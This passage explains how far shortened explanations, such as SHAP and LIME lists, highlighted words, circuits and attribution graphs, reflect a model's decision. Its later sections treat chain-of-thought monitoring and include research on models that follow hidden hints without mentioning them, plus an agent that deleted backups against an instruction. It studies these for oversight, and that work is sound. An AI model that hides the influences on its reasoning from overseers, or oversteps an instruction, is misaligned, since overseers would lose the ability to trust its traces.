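Guaranteed reasons tend to be long because they must hold even under the most favourable combination of everything left out. With only the three main reasons fixed, the chance that all nine others are favourable is 1 in 512, but a guarantee must cover that case too. Finding a guaranteed reason is easy for a model that adds up points. For a large neural network, someone would have to prove that no combination of hidden values changes the output, which can take an impractical amount of computing.

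A probabilistic sufficient reason relaxes the guarantee. The set S only has to satisfy

P( f(Z) = f(x), given that Z matches x on S ) ≥ δ

for a threshold δ that the designer chooses. With independent features and a threshold of 80%, the letter's three reasons are enough. At 95% the shortest set has seven features.

Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, looks for rules of this kind, such as "if she has lived there under a year and has recent late payments, the bank refuses". It adds conditions to the rule and tests each version on randomly altered records, until the rule holds in a large enough share of them, say 95%. Among the rules that pass, it favors the one that applies to the most cases. A loan officer may find such a rule easier to use than a list of numbers, because the rule describes when the bank would make the same decision again.

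These results all depend on how the hidden features vary. When the seven neighbourhood features move together, fixing one fixes them all, and the shortest guaranteed reason shrinks from eight features to four. One of those four is now a neighbourhood feature, so this version of the test reveals the factor that was left out of the letter. Many of the cases in the independent version are impossible people who live partly in a good area and partly in a bad one.

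If features are varied only in realistic combinations, a feature the model never uses can appear in a sufficient reason, because holding it fixed also fixes any feature that always goes with it. Independent variation is better for finding out what the model responds to, and realistic variation is better for finding out what happens to actual applicants. A sufficiency rate means little unless the bank says which method it used.

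### What the full list cannot tell the applicant

Even if she saw all twelve contributions, the applicant could not tell whether another year at the same address would help her. The −0.9 for length of residence is measured relative to the average applicant, so it does not show how a small change in her own length of residence would affect the result.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers any method that has the adding-up property and is linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

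The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over some range around the applicant's value, and at least some of the baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but a family containing only linear models does not, and for those models the attributions give the right answer.

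Under these assumptions, suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as a score that rises with a feature and one that falls. She applies some rule to the attributions. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects the second behaviour when that is present, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly rules it out. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

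when each is measured on the worst model for the rule. Someone who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would do as well.

The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the family has both. Attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output at a baseline depend on the model's behaviour all the way to that baseline, so changing the model far from the applicant can give her any attribution without changing its behaviour near her.

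A worst-case result doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time for one very simple family of curves. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images. The experiments did not include the tree-based models that many lenders use, so the exact results may not carry over to them.

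*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a milder version of the same weakness. In its tests, SHAP and LIME usually identified the top features correctly, but neither got the direction of change entirely right.

An adviser who wants to know what would change the decision should therefore run the model on altered records. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works if the model's output can't change too abruptly. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of the specified size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs usually takes little computing for a credit model. The applicant can't run these tests herself because only the bank has the model.

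### How far to trust the ranking

A method can answer "what if" questions poorly and still get the contributions right. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested five methods on models built as sums of separate parts, so that they could calculate the true contributions. They used 2,000 artificial models as well as models trained on real data. SHAP came closest to the true contributions. For neural networks trained on home-loan data, its average error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.193, on a scale where 0 means the right proportions and 1 means no relation to them. For a smoother statistical model of the same data, SHAP's error was 0.003 and LIME's was 0.949.

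All five methods got worse as the number of features grew and as more of them interacted. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that did poorly on the test models should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions. They also found that a method could predict the model's output accurately while getting the contributions wrong.

Without a known answer, people can only compare methods, and the methods often disagree. In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they met such disagreements in their daily work. Krishna and colleagues add in the 2024 version that practitioners often settle them with ad hoc rules of thumb. For Pratama and Tseng's loan model, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features overall but on only one of the top three. Home ownership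 ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A letter giving three reasons could therefore change almost completely with the method, even though a list of ten would look much the same.

The top feature can also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a serious recent late payment and was using 53% of her available credit. With the same record and the same model, her largest problem was the late payment when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, but her credit use when she was compared with people who had similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

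Even the same method can give a different list when rerun. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each case, with a new sample of 100 background cases each time. For a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the feature that led on average came first in only 70% of runs. Two runs on the same case had different top features 43% of the time. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that led on average came first in 96–97% of runs.

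The contributions barely changed between runs. But when two features have similar contributions, a small change is enough to swap their ranks, and a top-k list shows only the swap. Condensing the background data into clusters made the runs agree, but the resulting top three usually differed sharply from the one based on the full data. A list that stays the same across runs can therefore still be wrong, or at least measure something other than what was intended.

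Short lists can also hide changes in attribution. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of converting numerical inputs into broad bands. With the coarsest bands, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution moved to different features, enough to reorder the middle of the ranking. The top of the ranking never changed, so anyone monitoring only the top three features would have missed the shift.

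### How much real lists cover

Developers seldom publish the coverage of their lists, but Pratama and Tseng measured theirs on 100 applicants. On average, the four largest features accounted for 72.3% of the absolute attribution in a case. The median case needed six of the seventeen features to reach 80%. Across all cases combined, the top five features accounted for 67.4%. An earlier draft of the study gave that last figure as almost 75%, which is a good reason to calculate coverage instead of estimating it by eye.

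Their system passed only the top four features to a language model, which wrote a short explanation for the loan officer. In the one case they audited, the loan was as large as the applicant's annual income, and the loan amount made by far the biggest contribution, but the explanation left it out. The explanation also described three factors as raising the risk when their attributions showed they had lowered it. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that 72% coverage in the list is a poor guide to coverage in the text the officer reads.

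Coverage can vary widely within a single system. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examined features, or patterns in a language model's internal activity, that affected the model's predictions about demographic groups. The top 100 features accounted for 75–85% of the attribution in most layers but only about 30% in the first. A fixed number of top features that covers most of the attribution in one layer may therefore leave out most of it in another.

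*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses a measure that can help with choosing k. Let *p*ᵢ be feature *i*'s share of the absolute total. The effective number of features is

K = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

K is 1 when one feature has all the attribution and 12 when twelve features share it equally. For the refused applicant K is about 8.3, so any list of three features would leave out a good deal of the attribution.

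### What to report beside the list

A bank can say how much a top-k list covers without making the list any longer. For the loan example, the figures would be as follows, with the hidden features varying independently in the sufficiency test:

| Measure | Three adverse reasons | Five largest features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of absolute contribution | 55% | 82% |
| Share of net change | 117% | 61% |
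| Sufficiency rate (20% with nothing fixed) | 80% | 23% |
| Largest hidden group | Neighbourhood, −0.7 | Neighbourhood, −0.7 |
| Score without that group | +0.2, approved | +0.2, approved |

The absolute share is the easiest to compare across cases, but it depends on how the developer divides up the features. Net share shows whether hidden features offset the listed ones, but it becomes useless when the total change is small. If the applicant's score had fallen by only 0.1, the same three reasons would account for 2,100% of the fall. The sufficiency rate needs to be reported with the baseline refusal rate, because a sufficiency rate of 80% would mean nothing at a bank that refused 80% of all applicants.

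The last two rows matter most here because only they would lead a credit officer to ask about the applicant's address. They also require the most judgement, because someone who searches every combination of hidden features can always assemble a group large enough to look alarming by collecting all the negative ones. The bank should therefore choose its groups before it looks at individual cases, based on what the features measure and which of them tend to vary together. An auditor should be able to add groups, because the bank may have overlooked neighbourhood or chosen to leave it out.

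## Measuring what highlighted text or a pruned circuit leaves out

A credit model has few enough features to list, and each has a name. A contract that a language model reads before answering a question may run to thousands of words whose effects depend on one another, and the model itself has millions of internal parts that nobody has named. People shorten explanations of the model's answer by keeping only the words or internal parts that mattered most. To measure what a shortened explanation leaves out, researchers delete the parts it kept, or delete everything else, and see how the output changes.

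### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used scores for highlighted text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability a model gives to its original answer after reading the text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

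sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the highlights include everything the model relied on, deleting them should make it much less confident, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Sufficiency works as it did for the loan features, and a good score is close to zero.

Suppose the email in which the filter shaded "urgent", "invoice" and "today" reads in full, "Urgent: pay the attached invoice today or your account closes at midnight." The filter gives this email a 0.97 probability of fraud. The table gives invented values for the probabilities it would assign to parts of the email.

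| Shaded words | Fraud, shaded words alone | Fraud, shaded words deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| urgent, invoice, today | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| urgent, invoice, today, account, closes, midnight | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

With three words shaded, the sufficiency score is nearly perfect but the comprehensiveness score is very poor, because the unshaded threat to close the account provides the same evidence. An honest supplier who relied on the shading would rewrite the email without those three words, and the filter would block it again.

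The number of words to shade is usually a guess, so DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Using percentages lets them compare datasets whose texts average from 16 to nearly 4,800 tokens. But an average can hide the most useful finding. The email averages 0.10 for sufficiency and 0.30 for comprehensiveness over its three rows, and a designer couldn't tell from those figures that three shaded words leave out half the basis for the decision and six leave out very little.

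The scores also mean little without a comparison. On reports of medical trials, DeYoung and colleagues highlighted words by attention, the weights that govern how much a model draws on each word. The sufficiency score was −0.02, which looks nearly perfect on its own, but randomly chosen words scored −0.03.

DeYoung and colleagues found that, on movie reviews, attention matched the passages people had marked better than LIME did, but deleting the words attention ranked highest changed the model's confidence less than deleting LIME's top words. A highlight that looks right to a human reader may therefore be a worse guide to what the model used.

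### The trouble with broken text

Nobody sends an email that reads "urgent invoice today", so a filter trained on real emails was not trained on anything like it and might classify it as fraud just because it looks odd. Deleting words can also lower a model's confidence by making a sentence hard to parse, which makes the deleted words seem more important than they were.

One remedy is to make gaps a normal part of the training data. ROAR, a test that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, trains a new model on data from which the top-ranked features have been removed. Each cut-off needs its own model, which is practical for a small classifier but infeasible for a large language model. The new model is also not the one that made the decision. If someone deleted "urgent", "invoice" and "today" from every training email, the retrained filter would learn to rely on threats about closing accounts,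 even if the original filter had ignored them. Retraining is a good way to find out whether evidence remains in the text, but it can't show whether the original model used it.

Another remedy is to fill each gap with something plausible. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the values a removed feature would be likely to take, given everything that remains, is the only removal method that fits the standard axioms of probability. For text, a second model can write the fillers, and the tester averages the results over many versions. This takes more computing and depends on how well the second model writes. It can also put the deleted word back. After "pay the attached", the most likely filler is "invoice", so the filter's output may hardly change even if it relied heavily on that word.

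The cheapest reply is to rescale the score by the largest change that deletion could produce:

normalised comprehensiveness = [m(x) − m(x without r)] / [m(x) − m(blank text)]

If the filter gives a blank email a fraud probability of 0.10, the three shaded words account for 0.04 / 0.87, or about 5%, of the possible fall, and the six words account for 98%. Dividing by the possible fall helps in comparing models that differ in how confident they usually are. But the filter still has to score broken text, and now also a blank email, which is even stranger. The ratio also becomes unstable when the model is almost as sure about the blank email as about the real one.

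Subtracting the effect of random deletion takes little extra computation, and there is no good reason to leave it out. On short sentence pairs, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered a model's confidence by 0.44 on average, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.08, so about 0.36 of the drop came from which words were deleted rather than from deletion itself. Plausible fillers are worth the extra computation when someone will act on an individual explanation, because they test the model in use on text it might actually receive.

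A designer can also avoid the problem by building a system in which one part picks out words and another part answers from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such highlights as faithful by construction. The four such systems they tested on movie reviews scored between 0.75 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for a model that read everything. The part that picks the words still reads the whole text, however, so it might pass on "urgent" because of a threat that it leaves out.

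### Tracing an answer to sentences in a long source

Scoring every word becomes impractical when a language model answers from a long document. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets the user choose larger pieces to score, such as phrases, sentences or paragraphs. The tool deletes random sets of pieces, collects ten responses to each shortened prompt, and counts how many give a chosen answer. It uses these counts to estimate a Shapley value for each piece. At the usual maximum of just over 2,000 shortened prompts, one explanation would take more than 20,000 responses, so the interactive version uses only as many as it can collect in a reasonable time.

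The size of the pieces affects what the user learns. In one example, GPT-4o mini was asked whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the model correctly answered no. When whole sentences were scored, the top two contained the relevant facts, but the user couldn't tell whether the answer depended on tartare being the only dish. Splitting the sentences into phrases showed that it did, and raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. CafGa bases that score on how quickly the answer changes as it deletes or restores the top-ranked pieces. It counts deleted words rather than deleted pieces, because otherwise an explanation with one enormous piece could score well.

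A developer who can read the model's token probabilities can measure the effect of deletion more finely. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is tiny for a long answer, so it is easier to work with logarithms:

top-k drop = log p(answer, given the whole source) − log p(answer, given the source without its k top-ranked sentences)

Suppose a model reads a contract of 300 sentences and answers, "The warranty lasts 24 months." Clause 4 and an annex both state the term. With invented figures, the natural log-probability of the answer is −2.0 with the whole contract, −2.1 without the sentence in clause 4, −9.0 without either sentence, and −11.0 with no contract at all. Deleting the top sentence, the one in clause 4, lowers the log-probability by only 0.1, so an interface that cited only that sentence would be citing one the model could do without.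 Deleting the top two lowers it by 7.0, which makes the answer about 1,100 times less likely and accounts for 78% of the 9.0 that the whole contract contributed.

The figure without the contract is worth calculating every time. If it were −2.3, the model's answer would have depended little on the contract, and a citation would falsely reassure the reader.

Deleting sentences breaks text less than deleting words does, since a contract with one sentence missing still reads like a contract. The log-probability, however, measures only one exact wording of the answer. Without the annex, the model might instead generate "You are covered for two years", and the probability of the original sentence would fall even though the answer had not changed. CafGa can avoid this by checking whether each response entails the target answer, but with ten responses its score can change only in steps of a tenth.

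Developers can save computation by scoring paragraphs first and then splitting up only the highest-scoring one, as the automatic method MExGen does. Boyle and colleagues point out that this can miss important material in the other paragraphs. With the contract, the method might split up clause 4 but never the annex.

### What a complete circuit would have to include

Even a perfect set of cited sentences shows only what went into the model. Circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a behaviour, are meant to show what the model did with that input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) sets out three tests for circuits. Let F(M) be the full model's score on a task and F(C) the circuit's score when everything outside it is switched off.

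A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). This is a narrower use of "faithful" than usual, and really amounts to sufficiency. It is complete if the circuit and the model also react alike to damage, so that

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

is small for every set K of the circuit's parts. It is minimal if it has no idle parts, meaning that for each part there is some set of other parts whose removal makes that part matter.

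The completeness test detects when a description covers only one of the two identical circuits. Suppose the full model scores 3 and either copy alone also scores 3. If someone switches off the described copy in both the description and the model, the description scores 0 and the model still scores 3, so the description fails by the full 3 points. Thorough testing takes a lot of computation, because a circuit of only 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Researchers have to search for a damaging subset and can't be sure of finding one if it exists.

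The result also depends on whether researchers break one component in a working model (noising) or repair one component in a broken model (denoising). Where either of two components is enough, as in a logical OR, breaking one changes nothing, while repairing one restores the output. Where the model needs both, as in a logical AND, breaking one changes the output, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines the two procedures to recover both kinds of component, along with "adder" gates, whose inputs each contribute a share. The email filter contained an OR, so deleting the shaded words, a form of noising, didn't reveal their role because the threat was still there and was enough on its own.

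How large a circuit must be depends on how much of the network's output it has to reproduce. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a network, at each size, that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, could reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most likely next tokens). A circuit tested only on the model's top answer may therefore pass while missing much of what shaped the alternatives.

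### Anthropic's attribution graphs

A circuit in this sense describes a whole task, but an overseer usually wants to know about one output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method for diagramming the computation behind a single next token. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process it at each position. The neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for these layers, the cross-layer transcoder, whose units each tend to respond to something a person can name. These units are called features too, though they are patterns inside the network and not parts of its input.

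Putting the substitute in place of the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers used prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easy ones were out.)

A proxy that disagrees with the model half the time can't explain much by itself. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore copy the original's attention patterns and add error nodes, which hold whatever the substitute failed to reproduce at each layer and position. These nodes have no inputs and no interpretation. Adding them guarantees that the output matches the original's exactly, much as a bank could make any list of reasons add up by ending it with "all other features".

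The result is an attribution graph, in which arrows run from the prompt's tokens through features and error nodes to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes one for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California ones, its output changed to "Sacramento".

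Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. To calculate them, the researchers drop the signs of all the arrows and rescale them so that those entering each node sum to 1. If A is the table of these weights, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along all possible paths. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from somewhere other than error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node.

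The replacement score is much harder to raise than the completeness score. In a chain of five steps, where each node takes 90% of its input from the node before and 10% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which lengthens the paths, completeness fell only to 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

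### What pruning costs

An unpruned graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 arrows. Pruned nodes then count as errors in both scores. Ameisen and colleagues put the usual cost at about 20% of the completeness score, and give these figures for one prompt about an acronym:

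| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can lower the replacement score more than the completeness score, because cutting one node removes every path through it from the replacement score. If pruning lowered each node's explained share in the five-step chain by a fifth, from 0.90 to 0.72, the completeness score would also fall by a fifth, while the replacement score would fall by two thirds, from 0.59 to 0.19.

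Pruning a full graph works better than starting with a sparse one. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests by several organisations that had rebuilt the method. For a given final size, they got the best replacement scores by training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest.

Most readers see even shorter diagrams, for which researchers group related features by hand and draw only the groups they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams, which often omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers a way to score grouped diagrams. Its method cuts a graph from 600–5,000 features to 200–700, groups those automatically, and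 redefines both scores so that only the grouped features count.

### How often the graphs satisfy

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They built the tool and judged its success without a fixed standard, but they had little reason to understate that success.

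Some of the failures are visible as error nodes. Someone disguised a request for malware with jumbled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Almost every node on the jumbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a concern if the graphs are used for oversight, because strange inputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

Other failures do not affect the scores, because they do not count as errors. The method copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can score well and still omit how the model reached its answer. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model answered "B", and the graph traced this to the letter B beside the right option. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that step ran through attention. Neuronpedia,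 a website for exploring attribution graphs, now supports an extension by OpenMOSS that adds interpretable attention nodes for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

The graphs also show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which stay off when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model made something up, a reader would need to know what kept those features off, but the graph omits them by default.

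### Where the scores stand now

The most recent figures come from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). Its transcoder uses a fixed total of 360 active features per token, placed in whichever layers they help most, mainly the middle ones. On 100 prompts, this design scored best of the four compared. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders, reports higher scores on smaller models.

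| Source | Model studied | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.617 | 0.902 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, about 38% of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt, even before any pruning. The table doesn't prove that larger models are harder to explain, since the two projects used different prompts and transcoders. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and found that they rose with length. It leaves the reasons to future work.

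A higher replacement score can also come from a bigger explanation. Of the four designs Zhuo and colleagues compared, one older design reproduced the layers' outputs worst but had the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its 452 active features per token. At the extreme, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a graph that includes every neuron in the original MLP layers has a replacement score of 1. Such a graph has no error nodes, but no one could read it. Replacement scores should therefore be reported with the number of active features.

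Shabalin and Piotrowski also question whether transcoders are worth using. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a small trained correction. This matched the original model's outputs more closely than transcoders did, although the neurons reproduced individual layers less well. Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. The other features varied more between training runs, so retraining a transcoder could give a partly different account of the same computation. Some transcoders, however, had higher replacement scores at practical sizes and were far better at picking out narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases.

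An explanation can get a perfect score and still be false. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a toy model whose workings are known in advance. The model reaches its answer in several steps, but the transcoder can learn shortcuts that go straight from input to output. If the shortcuts reproduce every layer exactly, the error nodes are empty and both scores equal 1, even though the graph omits the intermediate steps.

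Only experiments on the original model can reveal this. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and found a correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the effects their graphs predicted. When they made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. An experiment like the swap from Texas to California can confirm one link and its effect on the answer, but a long chain needs to be checked link by link.

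## How much of a decision a full reasoning trace contains

In the example of the deleted backups, the full trace would help the administrator only because the agent wrote down the decisive step. If the agent had read the instruction to keep the backups and deleted them without writing anything about it, the trace would have the same gap as the summary. An attribution graph has error nodes that mark where the method failed, but nothing marks a gap in a trace, and the text can read smoothly across it.

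*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models write down their reasoning. On hard problems, models have to, because they can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single step. They also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done silently.

A model may need dozens of steps to find out what is filling a disk, but it needs hardly any to decide to ignore one line in a text file, so it would write that decision in the trace only out of habit. Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model did not need to write out its reasoning. On a hard task, some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace, but the incriminating part may still be missing.

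### The hint test

Without a true explanation to check a trace against, researchers plant an influence themselves and see whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava run this hint test as follows:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer, say A.
2. Put the question again with a cue for a different answer, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours C.
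3. Discard every question on which the model did not switch to C.
4. Have a second model judge whether each remaining trace mentions the cue.

The score is the share of switches in which the trace mentions the cue. The third step is there because omitting a cue that had no effect is hardly a flaw in a trace. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, tightens the test in two ways. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and its hints point to wrong answers, so that the model's own mistakes aren't counted as effects of the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model that is undecided between four options will sometimes choose the hinted one by chance.

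Turpin and colleagues used the test in 2023 and argued that traces are systematically unfaithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied it in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Both studies found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it, and their results made the test standard. The 2025 study still described traces as useful for noticing bad behaviour, but warned against relying on them alone.

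Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, and an answer key obtained through "unauthorized access". It words some of them more explicitly than Anthropic did, and notes that this may make models follow and mention the hints more often.

Zaman and Srivastava tried three kinds of hint on three small models. One was the professor hint, another put the answer in a metadata tag, and the third marked it with black squares after marking the right answers to some worked examples in the same way. The trace did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the switches, and in nearly all of them when the hint was metadata or black squares. Two larger models mentioned the hint somewhat more often, and the share of switches that left it out fell as low as 65% on one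 set of questions.

Their judge was poor at identifying which traces mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the traces it flagged actually did, and it flagged only 31% of those that did. These errors nearly cancel in the total, since about 116 traces mentioned the hint for every 100 it flagged. But most of its individual flags were wrong, so anyone who plans to act on single cases should first check the judge against human readers.

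### Left out or hidden

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that fails a hint test may only be incomplete, whereas the usual reading is that it gives reasons other than the real ones. To support this objection, they ran other tests on the traces that failed.

In one test, the researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots and asked the model for the answer again. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the failed traces, and for one small model given black squares, it changed for 60%. In another test, the researchers altered the model so that it "unlearned" one step of its reasoning, then checked whether it still gave the same answer without a trace. For the same small model, at least half of the failed traces that they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

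These results are good evidence that a trace can omit the hint and still contribute to the decision. They don't show that the trace contained everything important, because a trace can include some of the reasoning that produced a decision and leave out the rest. Passing one test of faithfulness is also weak evidence that a model would pass others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others.

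Zaman and Srivastava's most direct attempt to separate the two explanations is to run the model many times. If it leaves out the hint because a trace has room for only some of what influenced it, different runs should leave out different things, and the hint should appear in some of them. If the model cannot or will not report the hint, further runs should not help. They measure this with

faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

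Here *n* is the number of runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those whose traces mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random all omit the hint, so faithful@k is the chance that at least one mentions it.

Zaman and Srivastava ran each question 128 times. With the professor hint, faithful@16 came close to 0.9 for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, and stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata and black-squares hints, extra runs made little difference for any of the three. Of the larger models, Qwen-3-32B improved with more runs under all three hints, most of all under the professor hint. Llama-3.3-70B improved mainly under the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging,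 and a tag or a pattern of squares as something they can use without comment.

They also consider the objection that faithful@k merely picks out the lucky runs. They reply that luck would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curve for the professor hint climbs steeply and the others stay nearly flat. This reply is weaker than it looks, because different rates of mentioning the hint alone can produce both shapes. The table assumes that every run of every question has the same chance of mentioning the hint.

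| Chance that one trace mentions the hint | Chance that at least one of 16 does |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 13% | 89% |

A model that mentions professors 13% of the time and metadata 0.1% of the time would give one steep curve and one flat one whatever its reasons for leaving them out, so the measure shows how often traces mention a factor but not why the other traces omit it.

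### One trace, one reader

An overseer usually reads only one trace. In the table, a model with a faithful@16 of 0.89 omits the hint from 87% of its traces. If she reads one of those, she approves the decision without seeing that the hint was a factor, whether the model omitted it for lack of room or to conceal it.

The distinction matters more to someone who wants to fix the problem, because if omissions vary from run to run, a company can rerun the model on the same input several times and have a monitoring model read all the traces. Sixteen runs cost sixteen times as much, which may be acceptable for a decision worth thousands of pounds. A mention in another run still shows only what could have influenced this decision. The method also works worst for metadata, the hint that most resembles what an overseer would worry about, such as an answer key left in a file that the model can read.

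Some of the information missing from a trace may still be inside the model. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes applied after the model finished its trace detected reasoning steered by a hint better than monitors that read the trace. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did as well as the monitors.

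### When a hint works through the trace

A hint can reach the answer directly from the prompt, or it can first change what the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava separate these two routes by mixing prompts and traces that don't belong together. The following probabilities are invented:

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.05 |
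| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.25 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

Changing only the prompt gives a direct effect of 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Changing only the trace gives an indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. In this example the hint works mainly by changing the trace, even if the trace never mentions it.

In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every dataset. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with metadata, but smaller with black squares. Oddly, the indirect effect was negative for Qwen-3-32B with metadata. The traces it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint must have worked directly.

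The direct route is the shortcut that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes. The paper also offers a measure that needs no planted hint. It compares how strongly the answer depends on the words of the prompt with how strongly it depends on the words of the trace. The tester needs access to the model's internals to calculate it.

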